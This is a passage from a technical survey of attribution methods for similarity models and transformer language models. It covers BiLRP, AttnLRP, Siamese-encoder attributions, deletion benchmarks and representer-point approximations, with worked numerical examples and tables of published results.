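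It seems better to keep the original tree and blank out the word. But a word in a dependency tree comes with grammatical nodes, which can be removed too. The trees for "a cat" and "a dog" share ten fragments. Blanking "a" removes four of them, and also removing its determiner node raises the loss to seven. Blanking "cat" removes none, and also removing its noun node raises the loss to four. Blanking only the word measures the word itself, while removing its node too measures the word together with its place in the sentence. When the nodes are removed too, the losses add up to 11 out of 10 because some fragments contain both nodes and are counted twice.

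Deleting one word at a time also reveals little about how words work together. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) explains models that measure the similarity between an image and a text. It defines the explanation over every possible way of masking parts of the two inputs, and scores each token and each pair of tokens. A seven-word question has 128 masked versions, so comparing each version with 500 landmarks would take 64,000 comparisons. A twenty-word question has more than a million versions, so one would have to sample them.

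### Similarity between sentence embeddings

A neural encoder computes a sentence vector that depends on all the words of the sentence. When the kernel is the dot product of two such vectors, it multiplies them, so the similarity splits most naturally over pairs of words, one from each sentence. Opitz and colleagues conclude that ordinary single-input attribution isn't enough to explain similarity models.

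Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced BiLRP for this purpose. It runs LRP once for each coordinate of each sentence vector and then combines the results. As an invented example, let the new question have the vector (2, 1) and the landmark the vector (1, 1), so that their similarity is 3. LRP divides the coordinates like this:

| Word | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
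|---|---|---|
| "year" in the new question | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| "what" in the new question | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| "year" in the landmark | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| "what" in the landmark | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The relevance of a pair is the dot product of its two rows. For "year" and "year", it is 1.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.41. It is 0.61 for "what" and "what", 0.29 for "year" in the question and "what" in the landmark, and 0.69 for "what" in the question and "year" in the landmark. The four relevances add up to 3. Eberle and colleagues prove that relevance is conserved in this way for networks of rectified linear units without biases.

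Adding up the pairs for each word of the new question gives 1.70 for "year" and 1.30 for "what". These are the parts k_t(x, ℓ) that the formula for token relevance needs. Multiplying the new question's rows by the landmark's vector gives the same parts with less computation, without using the landmark's individual words. For "year", the result is again 1.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.70. Once the network has processed the sentence, LRP divides relevance in fixed proportions, so a program could add up the shares from all 500 landmarks at the sentence vector and then make a single pass down to the words. This again follows from the formulas and is not a published experiment. The table of pairs is necessary only for showing which word in the landmark matches which word in the question, information that the written explanations lack.

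Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a small network trained to count the matches between two random sequences of six digits. The network's mean squared error fell to about 0.001, so a correct explanation should give all the relevance to the matching digits. With the γ-rule at a setting of 0.09, BiLRP came closer to this than three simpler methods. With γ at zero, BiLRP becomes Hessian × Product, the counterpart of gradient × input for pairs. This method also found the matches but added some spurious negative relevance.

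The test reasonably assumes that two models with the same outputs should have the same explanation. But the network learned only from inputs that represent actual digits, so its slopes in other directions could differ from those of the counting rule without reducing its accuracy. Some of the relevance that the test treats as spurious may therefore describe the network correctly.

They also recommend checking a similarity model in this way before training anything on top of it. In one case, a network gave high similarity to pairs of old astronomical illustrations that were the same apart from a rotation. BiLRP attributed the similarity mainly to parts at the centre and border that hadn't moved, so the high score was weak evidence that the network recognises rotated shapes. The advice applies to a KDA because every explanation by landmark depends on the kernel.

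### Text similarity in transformers

*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) applied BiLRP to sentences, using versions of the LRP rules for transformers. One of these rules treats the denominator of a normalisation step as a constant, as in the first column of the Oklahoma comparison.

For a test with known answers, they trained the language model BERT to predict how many nouns two sentences have in common. The correct explanation consists of the pairs of identical nouns. They measured agreement with it by cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect:

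| Method | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| BiLRP | 0.81 |
| Comparing the final token vectors directly | 0.67 |
| Hessian × Product | 0.62 |

Direct comparison did worse because it matched all identical tokens, not just nouns. The gap between 0.81 and 1 may be partly due to the model, which didn't follow the rule perfectly. Its predictions on test sentences had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts. Counting shared nouns is also much simpler than judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

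A second test is closer to what a word-level explanation of a KDA would need. Vasileiou and Eberle scored each token by summing the relevance of all the pairs that include it, then rebuilt the sentence by adding its tokens back, most relevant first. The sentence vector approached that of the complete sentence faster with BiLRP's ranking than with the other rankings, for every model and dataset they tried. So the top tokens determine much of the vector. But the test doesn't involve a classifier, and a token can move the vector a long way in a direction that doesn't affect the class.

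Their analysis also shows why the choice of encoder matters. They measured each encoder's rank correlation with human similarity ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs, where 100 is a perfect correlation. Plain BERT scored 20.3 when they used the vector of its opening marker and 47.3 when they averaged all the token vectors. SBERT, a version trained for sentence similarity, scored 84.7. In the averaged version of BERT, the largest positive contribution came from matching the end-of-sentence markers that BERT adds, which aren't words. A KDA with this kernel might use a sensible landmark in its explanation for a reason unrelated to the meaning of either sentence.

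Even the models trained for similarity often match words fairly literally. For biomedical sentences that SBERT rated as similar, the top pairs included "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancer". Scores were lower across languages. Multilingual BERT scored only 24.8 to 35.5 when the two sentences were in different languages, compared with 47.3 to 58.5 for single-language and multilingual versions when both were in the same language (English, German, Russian or Chinese). This makes English landmarks less promising for explaining Italian robot commands.

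### Exact totals, and how many pairs they need

*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) splits a similarity score over pairs of tokens without using LRP. A Siamese encoder processes two inputs with the same network and compares the results. The method starts from a neutral reference made of padding tokens, moves in small steps towards the real sentence, and averages, over these steps, how strongly each coordinate of the sentence vector responds to changes in the input. Doing this for both sentences and multiplying the results gives a table with one value per token pair. The sum of these values converges to the model's score as the steps get smaller. The switches in the tree-kernel derivation use the same averaging idea.

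An exact total requires changes to the model. The reference must have zero similarity to every sentence, so they subtract its vector from all the others. They also replace cosine similarity with an unnormalised dot product, because one can't normalise a vector of zeros. After retraining, their best model scored 85.9 against human ratings, compared with 87.6 for the standard version. That is a small price for someone building a KDA from scratch, who needs to choose a kernel anyway. (A later version of the method works approximately on unmodified models.)

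The accuracy also depends on the layer where the division stops. At the ninth layer of their best model, 50 steps gave an average error of 0.005. At the seventh layer, it took 1,000 steps to reach an error of 0.002, and for layers closer to the words the error hadn't begun to settle after 2,500 steps. A model based on RoBERTa did better, with an error of about 0.01 at the input itself. The stopping layer matters because a vector at the ninth layer already contains information from the surrounding words, so even an accurate division there isn't quite a division among words.

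The exact total doesn't prove that the attributions are correct and faithful, because many different tables have the same total, as with the three ways of dividing "a cat". Möller and colleagues argue that it does. Opitz and colleagues, with Möller as second author, are more careful in their 2025 overview, where they state that no current method is guaranteed to be faithful and recommend treating each one as a separate piece of evidence.

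The model's similarity score is spread over many token pairs, which makes it hard to explain briefly. On average, the top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the score, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. To bring the deviation below 5%, Möller and colleagues needed at least 78% of the pairs. The Oklahoma and *Jaws* questions have 7 and 8 words, which makes 56 pairs if each word is one token. The top 5% would be about three pairs, and 78% would be 44. An explanation such as "these two questions match on 'year'" may be right, but quoting only the top pair or two gives no assurance that they account for the similarity.

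Pairwise tables also take a lot of computation. BiLRP needs one backward pass per coordinate for each sentence, and Vasileiou and Eberle report about two minutes for a pair of sentences with 768 coordinates on one graphics card. BiLRP allows reuse, so someone with 500 fixed landmarks could calculate each landmark's half once and store it. If each sentence takes half of the two minutes, preparation would take about eight hours and each new question about a minute.

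ColBERT, a retrieval model that Opitz and colleagues discuss, avoids the backward passes. It keeps a vector for every token, finds the best match in the other text for each token of the query, and adds up the scores of these matches. The similarity is thus a sum over the words of the input, as the formula for token relevance requires. But it is asymmetric, so it doesn't produce the kind of Gram matrix that the Nyström layer needs. And since each token's vector depends on its context, a match between two vectors isn't necessarily a match between the two words.

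### Recent work on retrieval and word pairs

Search systems have a similar problem to a KDA, because they rank documents by similarity to a query and users want to know why a document came first. *IMRNNs* (2026) adds a trained component that adjusts the vectors for each query, then uses a pseudo-inverse to translate the adjustments back into keywords. Much like the Tor Vergata group with its landmarks, it presents the keywords as part of the mechanism and not as an explanation after the fact. But the keywords only describe what the added component changed and don't explain the similarity the original encoder had already computed.

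*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) starts from an LRP method for transformers and scores pairs of tokens within a single text. In a prompt about a vegan recipe, the ordinary token scores ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, while the pair scores also picked out "honey" with "butter". Pair scores would be useful for the Oklahoma question too, because "what" and "year" get separate scores of +0.4 and +0.6, although the two words together show that the answer is a number.

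The closest match to the landmark setting is *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026), which studies models that write out some reasoning before they turn a query into a vector. It holds the candidate documents' vectors fixed, as one would with landmarks, and divides the similarity among the tokens of the written reasoning. It also explains the difference between the similarity to the right candidate and the similarity to a plausible wrong one, so a positive score means that a token contributes more to the similarity with the right candidate. One could compare two landmarks of different classes in the same way. According to the paper, these scores alone don't establish that changing a token would change what the system retrieves, so it also alters the token vectors and reruns the model.

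## Applying LRP directly to the tokens of a language model

Most language models have no landmarks. They take a word vector for each token as input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can trace relevance back to the numbers in that vector. This gives the relevance of each token directly, without dividing up a kernel value, but the explanation cannot cite a familiar example.

Each number in a word vector gets a relevance of its own. The relevance of token *t* is the sum over the entries *d* of its vector:

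R_t = Σ_d R_(t,d)

If the vector of "year" had three entries with relevances of +0.9, −0.5 and +0.2, the token's relevance would be their sum, +0.6. Summing preserves the total relevance, but positive and negative entries can cancel, as can the shares from different landmarks.

### Convolutional and recurrent networks

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, were the first to apply LRP to language. Their network is now of historical interest, but later papers still use versions of their deletion test. The network sorted messages from 20 internet newsgroups by topic, with 11,314 messages for training and 7,532 for testing. It turned each word into a vector of 300 numbers, slid 800 filters over pairs of neighbouring words, and kept only each filter's highest response in the message. LRP passes all of a filter's relevance to the pair of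 words that produced this response, so words outside these pairs get none. The network was right about 80% of the time, close to the best published result of 83%.

They compared LRP with sensitivity analysis, which scores a word by the squared slope of the class score with respect to the word's vector. They used the 4,963 test messages with at least 100 words, computed relevance for the true topic, and deleted words by setting their vectors to zero. In messages that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the most relevant words first. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP's ranking, more slowly with sensitivity analysis, and most slowly with random deletion. In misclassified messages, they deleted the words with the lowest scores first. Accuracy rose with LRP's ranking because words with negative relevance had counted against the right topic. Sensitivity analysis had less effect than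 random deletion.

The result for misclassified messages is weak evidence against sensitivity analysis, because a squared slope can't be negative and its lowest scores mark unimportant words. Gradient × input keeps the sign, so it would have been a closer comparison. But this network consists of filters, rectifiers, a maximum and a linear layer, so the equivalence that Ancona and colleagues proved suggests it would have given nearly the same scores as LRP. The experiment therefore mostly shows that multiplying the slope by the input helps. The sign also helps readers. In a message about space, LRP gave the word "ride" strongly negative relevance for every topic shown except motorcycles, while sensitivity analysis highlighted it as mildly relevant whatever the topic.

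LRP needs a further rule for recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. The LSTM, long the most common kind, multiplies a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the signal passes. In 2017 Leila Arras and three colleagues extended LRP to these networks by giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. For example, if a signal of 4 is multiplied by a gate of 0.5, and the product has a relevance of 2, the signal gets all of that relevance. The gate still has an indirect effect because it determines the size of the product. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in most language models, but they also multiply signals by computed weights, and the same rule is used for them too.

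### Where the plain rules fail in a transformer

A transformer's attention heads let each token collect information from other tokens. The head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. For a token with query q, the output is

s_i = q · k_i / √d  p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_k exp(s_k)  o = Σ_i p_i v_i

Here k_i and v_i are the key and value of token *i*, and *d* is the length of the key. The scores s_i measure how well each key matches the query. The softmax turns them into attention weights p_i that add up to one, and the output o is the sum of the values weighted by p_i.

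In a small invented example, the tokens "what" and "year" have vectors with a single entry, 1 for "what" and 3 for "year". The values are the same as the vectors. The head collects information for "year", and the matching scores are 0.55 for "what" and 1.65 for "year". The softmax gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75, so the output is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5. We assume this is also the logit for NUMBER.

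The ε-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution, was made for layers with fixed weights. In the product of attention weights and values, both factors depend on the input. Suppose this product has a relevance of 2.5. Treating the weights as fixed gives all 2.5 to the values, and treating the values as fixed gives all 2.5 to the weights. Applying the ε-rule directly amounts to doing both, so the total relevance becomes 5.0. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that this doubling happens in general.

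The softmax causes a different problem. An early solution was to pass each attention weight's relevance unchanged to its matching score, as LRP does for a rectifier. But a matching score can be zero while its attention weight is well above zero. The next step of LRP then divides by that zero, or by a tiny ε, and the relevance becomes huge. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, the heatmap looked like random noise, and the relevances reached about ±10¹⁵, compared with a range of −4 to 4 under better rules.

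Layer normalisation, which transformers use to keep activations at a steady size, makes nearly all the relevance disappear under gradient × input. It subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation. The list (3, 1) becomes (1, −1), and so does (6, 2). Since doubling the input changes nothing, the slopes multiplied by the inputs must add up to zero, as they did for the normalised kernel. In practice the standard deviation includes a small constant ε under the square root, and Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that the share of relevance that survives is

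1 − Var / (Var + ε)

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, that is about one part in a million.

Gradient × input also fails to conserve relevance in attention heads. Ali and colleagues prove that, for centred inputs, the total relevance changes by twice the covariance between the matching scores and the token vectors, multiplied by the slope of the model's score. The relation also holds in the example, where the covariance is 0.41 and the slope is 1, so the relevances add up to 3.32 instead of the logit's 2.5.

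### Treating the weights as constants, or going through the softmax

The solution of Ali and colleagues is to treat the attention weights as constants while computing the explanation. The head then becomes an ordinary linear layer, and the ratio rule applies:

R(v_i) = Σ_d [ p_i v_(i,d) / o_d ] × R(o_d)

This is the LSTM rule again, with the attention weight as the gate. They also treat the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean:

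R(x_i) = Σ_j [ x_i (δ_ij − 1/N) / Σ_k x_k (δ_kj − 1/N) ] × R(y_j)

Here x and y are the values before and after normalisation, N is the number of values in the mean, and δ_ij is 1 if *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation cancels out of the fraction.

The drawback is that queries and keys get no relevance from the attention weights. In the example, the network has to match the query of "year" with the keys before it can give "year" three times the weight of "what", but the explanation leaves this step out.

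AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, includes it. For a product of two factors, each factor gets half:

R(p_i) = Σ_d p_i v_(i,d) × R(o_d) / (2 o_d + ε)

The values get the other half, and no relevance appears from nowhere. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint result by averaging over all orders in which the contributors could arrive. If either factor is zero the product is zero, so the two contribute equally. At the softmax, the rule is

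R(s_i) = s_i × ( R(p_i) − p_i Σ_k R(p_k) )

A matching score of zero gets zero relevance, which prevents the explosion. But the total relevance of the scores usually differs from that of the weights. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a hidden bias, since a softmax over two tokens gives each a weight of 0.5 even when both matching scores are zero. For layer normalisation, they keep the rule of Ali and colleagues and add a derivation.

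In the example, the two weighted values are 0.25 and 2.25. AttnLRP gives half of each to the values (0.125 and 1.125) and the other half to the attention weights. The softmax rule turns the weights' shares into −0.10 for the matching score of "what" and +0.31 for that of "year". Each matching score is itself a product of a query and a key, so its relevance again splits in half. The query belongs to "year", which therefore gets half of the first score and all of the second. The totals are:

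| Method | "what" | "year" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | +0.04 | +3.28 | 3.32 |
| Attention weights constant | +0.25 | +2.25 | 2.50 |
| AttnLRP | +0.07 | +1.38 | 1.46, with 1.04 left to the hidden bias |
| Fall in the logit when the word's vector is set to zero | −0.02 | +2.00 | |

All the methods give "year" by far the highest score. AttnLRP comes closer than constant weights to the effect of deleting "what", because it accounts for how "what" draws attention away from "year", but constant weights come closer for "year" itself. A single head with invented numbers can't support broad conclusions, but this example does show that including the softmax doesn't always make the scores more accurate.

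Adding the same number to both matching scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but under the softmax rule, each increase of 1 moves about 0.19 of relevance from the score of "what" to the score of "year". Logits have a similar problem, as discussed earlier.

The result also depends on how a token is deleted. If "what" is removed from the sentence instead of having its vector set to zero, "year" gets all the attention and the logit rises from 2.5 to 3.0. The presence of "what" therefore lowers the logit by 0.5, although every method in the table gives it positive relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines the disagreement between LRP and removing one part of the input at a time. The example suggests that they disagree partly because attention weights must add up to one, so removing a token increases the weights of the others.

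### What the deletion tests found

Ali and colleagues tested their rules on transformers that classify film reviews, tweets and lines of dialogue. They replaced every token with a marker for an unknown word, then restored the original tokens, most relevant first, and recorded the probability of the correct class. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, so a high score means that a few top-ranked tokens are enough for the right answer. Attention rollout, one of the rival methods, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network.

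| Method | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | Emotion in tweets | Hate in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.640 |
| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.554 | 0.659 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.772 |
| LRP, only attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.797 |
| LRP, only normalisers constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.829 |
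| LRP, both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement comes from holding the normalisers in layer normalisation constant. Fixing the attention weights alone made the IMDB result slightly worse than gradient × input. Once the normalisers were constant, fixing the attention weights added between 0.001 and 0.015. This fits the theory, in which layer normalisation destroys nearly all the relevance while attention heads only distort it. In a second test, Ali and colleagues removed the least relevant tokens first and measured how far the logits moved. LRP with both changes again did better than gradient × input. On SST-2, its error was 1.56, compared with 2.10 for gradient × input.

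Achtibat and colleagues used much larger models. For Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, they deleted tokens by setting their vectors to zero, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order. The score is the area between the curves from the two runs, and a random ranking scores about zero. The tasks were classifying IMDB reviews and predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. They also asked Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL questions about short passages and checked how often the most relevant token lay inside the annotated answer.

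| Method | Llama 2, reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answer found | Flan-T5, answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% | 3% |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 5% | 2% |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
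| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a path from a neutral input to the real one, here over 20 steps. On Llama 2, it clearly beat gradient × input, which hardly did better than chance. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to the noisy slopes of deep networks. Attention rollout did worse than random on both Llama 2 tasks, which is evidence against treating attention weights as an explanation.

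AttnLRP has the best results for Llama 2 by a wide margin, but the question-answering results are more mixed. On Flan-T5, rollout weighted by gradients found the answer as often as AttnLRP did. On Mixtral, AtMan, which suppresses the attention to one token at a time, matched the annotated answer better when the comparison included all tokens with positive relevance (an overlap of 0.83, compared with 0.72 for AttnLRP). A model may legitimately use words outside the answer, so these two columns mainly measure plausibility.

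The softmax rule for attention accounts for only part of AttnLRP's lead. Achtibat and colleagues started with constant weights everywhere and switched to AttnLRP's rules one type of layer at a time. On the film reviews, the new attention rules raised the score from 1.72 to 2.09, and the rules for Llama's feed-forward layers, which multiply two signals much as an LSTM does, raised it to 2.50. In Mixtral, the share of answers found rose from 50% to 70% with the attention rules, to 78% with the feed-forward rules, and to 96% with new rules for the router, the part of the network that chooses which of several sub-networks process a token. Flan-T5 has no gated feed-forward layers or routers, and AttnLRP gains only about three points there.

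### The best method depends on the model

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) evaluates explanations without deletion, using about 29,000 natural sentences in which the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The subject determines the correct verb form, so a good explanation should mark the subject as relevant. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens, counting only sentences where the model chose the correct verb.

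| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 87% | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 69% | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Size of the gradient | 78% | 59% | 58% | 28% | 28% |
| Gradient × input | 29% | 26% | 32% | 37% | 38% |
| Random | 8% | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

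ALTI-Logit also divides up the logit and treats attention weights as constants. Unlike LRP, it doesn't trace the contribution of each feed-forward layer back to the tokens. Despite this apparent limitation, ALTI-Logit found the subject more often than either form of LRP in both GPT-2 models. On Llama 3.2 the order is reversed, and AttnLRP leads by a wide margin.

Arras and colleagues can't explain the difference, because most components of these models are similar. Llama's gated feed-forward layers are an obvious candidate, since AttnLRP's rule for them helped it so much in Llama 2, but AttnLRP also beat constant weights on BERT, which has no such gates. These results contradict the claim that AttnLRP is generally the most faithful method, so anyone who wants to explain a new model should test a few methods on it first.

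The outcome also depends on the measure. On BERT base, the size of the gradient alone placed the subject slightly higher on average than AttnLRP did. Even the best method gave the subject only about 41% of the positive relevance. Some of the relevance given to other words may be correct. In "these keys are", the word "these" also shows that the verb should be plural, but the benchmark counts its relevance as an error. An earlier benchmark took the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, even when it belonged to another verb. Correcting the subjects raised ALTI-Logit's ranking score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

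### Relevance for positions

A transformer needs explicit information about the order of its tokens. Older models such as BERT add a position vector to each word vector before the first layer, and LRP propagates relevance back only as far as their sum. Part of the relevance assigned to "year" may therefore come from its position as the second word of the question rather than from the word itself.

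When the position vector is added to the word vector, one can separate their relevance by multiplying each vector by the slopes. If the word vector is (2, 1), the position vector is (1, −1) and the slopes are 0.5 and 0.4, the word gets 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.4 and the position gets 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.1. This is harder in Llama models, which rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Position then affects the result only through the attention weights, so a method that treats those weights as constants can't give any relevance to position, however important the word order is.

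*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that this positional attribution is what explanations of transformers have been missing. It may not matter much for a short question, but it should matter more for a task like subject-verb agreement, where the model has to find the right noun among several and each noun's position is part of the evidence.

### From tokens to neurons and circuits

LRP assigns a relevance to every neuron it passes on its way down to the tokens. As early as 2019, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* applied LRP to a transformer to find which attention heads matter, stopping at the layer of interest rather than continuing to the input.

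Achtibat and colleagues then manipulated the neurons they had found. The small language model Phi-1.5 continued the text "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, they identified a neuron in layer 17 that responds to texts about cold weather. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a layer 18 neuron that had been relevant for predicting "sweets" in a different prompt, the model continued with "the candy store" instead. Amplifying a third neuron, which responds to dryness and thirst, produced "desert".

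These interventions are better evidence than a heatmap because they test whether the neuron affects the output. But they don't quite test the relevance score, because amplifying almost any neuron enough will change what a model writes. A better experiment would compare switching off the most relevant neurons with switching off others that are equally active.

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task. The usual way to find one is to alter a component's activation and rerun the model, which takes at least one run per component. In 2025, Arras and colleagues noted that gradients can replace many of these runs and suggested that LRP might do so more accurately, since it usually did better than gradients on tokens. Relevance patching, or RelP, applies this idea to circuits in language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) proposes another way to attribute a model's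 output to its components with little computation. A list of heads and neurons is less useful than a list of words to a reader who wants to know why a question was classified as NUMBER, unless someone has already worked out what those heads and neurons do.

### Choosing which output to explain

LRP explains one score at a time. This suits a question classifier, which gives one answer, but a language model writes many tokens. Flan-T5 usually answered directly, so Achtibat and colleagues explained only the first token of its answer. For Mixtral, which wrote full sentences, they found the tokens that contained the actual answer, computed a heatmap for each, and added the heatmaps. A single backward pass can compute this sum if it starts from the logits of all the answer tokens at once.

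An explanation of a later token depends on all the text before it, including the tokens the model has already generated. In one example, Llama 2 is given an article about Mount Everest and has to generate the height an expedition reached in 1922. The text so far ends with "reached 8,", and the next token is "3". The explanation covers only that digit, given that the answer already starts with 8. Explaining where the whole number came from requires explaining its other tokens as well.

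As with a KDA, starting from the logit is better than starting from the probability, because AttnLRP's softmax rule would give the logit of a nearly certain token a relevance close to zero. Achtibat and colleagues leave out the final softmax for all but one of the methods they compare.

Here too, the difference between two logits is often more informative than a single logit. In their grammar test, Arras and colleagues explained the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form. In "the keys to the cabinet are", many words raise the logits of both "are" and "is" because they lead up to a verb, and subtraction cancels this effect. LRP's rules are linear in the starting relevance, so explaining the difference takes only one backward pass.

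The choice of alternative determines what the explanation is about. In the Everest example, comparing "3" with "5" helps explain why the model predicted this particular digit, while comparing "3" with "metres" would mostly explain why a digit comes next at all. For a classifier, the class with the second-highest score is usually a sensible alternative, but a language model's second most likely token may just be a different spelling of the first.

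Ali and colleagues used the contrast between positive and negative sentiment to look for bias in a version of DistilBERT, a smaller BERT model, that was trained on film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. However, Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the model most strongly towards a positive prediction, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" pushed it towards a negative one. Relevance scores help here because a name may occur mostly in good reviews without affecting the model. But each score depends on the sentence the name appears in, so replacing the name and rerunning the model would be a useful check.

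### Special tokens

Language models add markers to their input, such as one for the start of the text, and explanation methods can assign these markers a lot of relevance. In the Everest example, LRP with constant weights assigned a large share of the relevance to the start marker, whereas AttnLRP assigned the most to the correct digit in the article. ALTI-Logit also assigned high relevance to the start marker in Llama 3.2.

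It seems better to report the marker's relevance on a separate line, like the bias of a KDA, than to remove it from the heatmap and rescale the rest, which would make the words falsely appear to account for the whole score. Explaining the difference between two output tokens' logits may also help, since whatever the marker contributes equally to both cancels out. If the marker still has a large share of the relevance, it probably carries information about the choice between them. In later layers, its vector can contain information from other tokens if the model lets the marker attend to them, as BERT does. In models like Llama, tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the start marker attends only to itself.

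### Memory and software

Explaining a text of 1,000 tokens by deleting one token at a time takes 1,000 runs of the model, while LRP takes only one forward and one backward pass. But the backward pass needs the activations of every layer, and storing them takes a lot of memory.

Checkpointing reduces this memory use. It stores the activations of only some layers and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them, which amounts to a second forward pass. Achtibat and colleagues list memory use as growing with the square root of the number of layers, although their text calls the growth logarithmic. With square-root growth, 64 layers would mean a factor of 8 instead of 64. Even so, four 40-gigabyte graphics cards didn't have enough memory to explain the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 this way with a full context of 4,096 tokens, though they had enough for deletion methods. Achtibat and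 colleagues also couldn't use FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, because several of the methods they compared need the attention weights.

These limits matter for anyone who wants to use LRP on current open-weight models. The language models in the tests above had at most a few tens of billions of parameters, and the results for Llama 3.2 come from versions with 1 and 3 billion. Achtibat and colleagues compressed Mixtral's weights to 4 bits to save memory but left open how this affects the relevances.

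The software is simpler than the equations suggest. Ali and colleagues point out that their rules are the same as gradient × input with the attention weights and standard deviations "detached", an instruction that makes a neural-network library treat a computed number as a constant. Adding it in the right places changes the slopes but not the model's output. In 2025, Arras and colleagues extended the trick to AttnLRP. For a product ab, the program computes

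½ab + detached(½ab)

The sum still equals ab, but only half of it responds to changes in a and b, so each factor gets half the relevance. Their toolbox, LRPx, ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT, the original AttnLRP library, on BERT base and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B. This comparison may be out of date, because the documentation page *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers* now describes LXT's explicit implementation of the rules as the slow version. The page's quickstart example covers Llama and many other models.

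Both approaches require adapting the code to each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which is designed to work with any model. Neural-network libraries already record every operation of a forward pass in a graph to compute gradients. DynamicLRP walks backwards through this graph and applies a propagation rule to each operation. An operation normally passes its relevance on only after it has received relevance from every operation that used its result.

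A simple test can catch many mistakes, whatever the software. Arras and colleagues recommend setting all the biases in the model to zero and checking that the token relevances add up to the logit. With AttnLRP, the sum will still fall short of the logit because the softmax keeps its hidden bias, so the check works best with the attention weights held constant.

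## Approximating an existing network with a kernel machine

A kernel-based deep architecture (KDA) can cite examples because its designer trained it on similarities to them. Someone who already has a fine-tuned BERT model has no such list of similarities. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can tell them which tokens mattered, but to cite familiar examples they need to write the network's score for a class in another form, at least approximately:

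f(x) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i K(x, x_i)

The sum runs over the training examples x_i, where w_i is a weight, K is a kernel and b is a constant. Each term is one training example's contribution to the score, much like the relevance of a landmark. The methods below differ in their kernels and in how they find the weights.

### Using only the last layer

Most neural classifiers end in a linear layer, which computes each logit as the dot product of a weight vector w and the final feature vector h(x). Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, show that w can itself be a weighted sum of training examples. Suppose that training adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of w to the average loss over *n* examples, and that it ends where the slope of this total is zero:

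(1/n) Σ_i (∂L_i/∂f) h(x_i) + 2λw = 0

L_i is the loss on example *i*. Solving for w and multiplying by h(x) gives

f(x) = Σ_i α_i h(x_i)·h(x), with α_i = −(1/2λn) ∂L_i/∂f

The kernel is the dot product of two final feature vectors, and the terms of the sum are the "representer values" of the training examples.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, α_i is (y_i − p_i)/(2λn), where y_i is 1 if example *i* belongs to the class and 0 if not, and p_i is the network's probability for the class. Suppose 2λn is 0.1 and the network gives "The film Jaws was made in what year?" a 90% probability of being a NUMBER question. Its weight for that class is then (1 − 0.9)/0.1, or +1. If the network gives "What is the Ohio state bird?", an ENTITY question, a 5% probability of being a NUMBER question, that question's weight is −0.5. An example that the network classifies correctly with near certainty has almost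 no weight, however similar it is to the new question. This is a drawback for explanations, because the clearest cases often make the best analogies.

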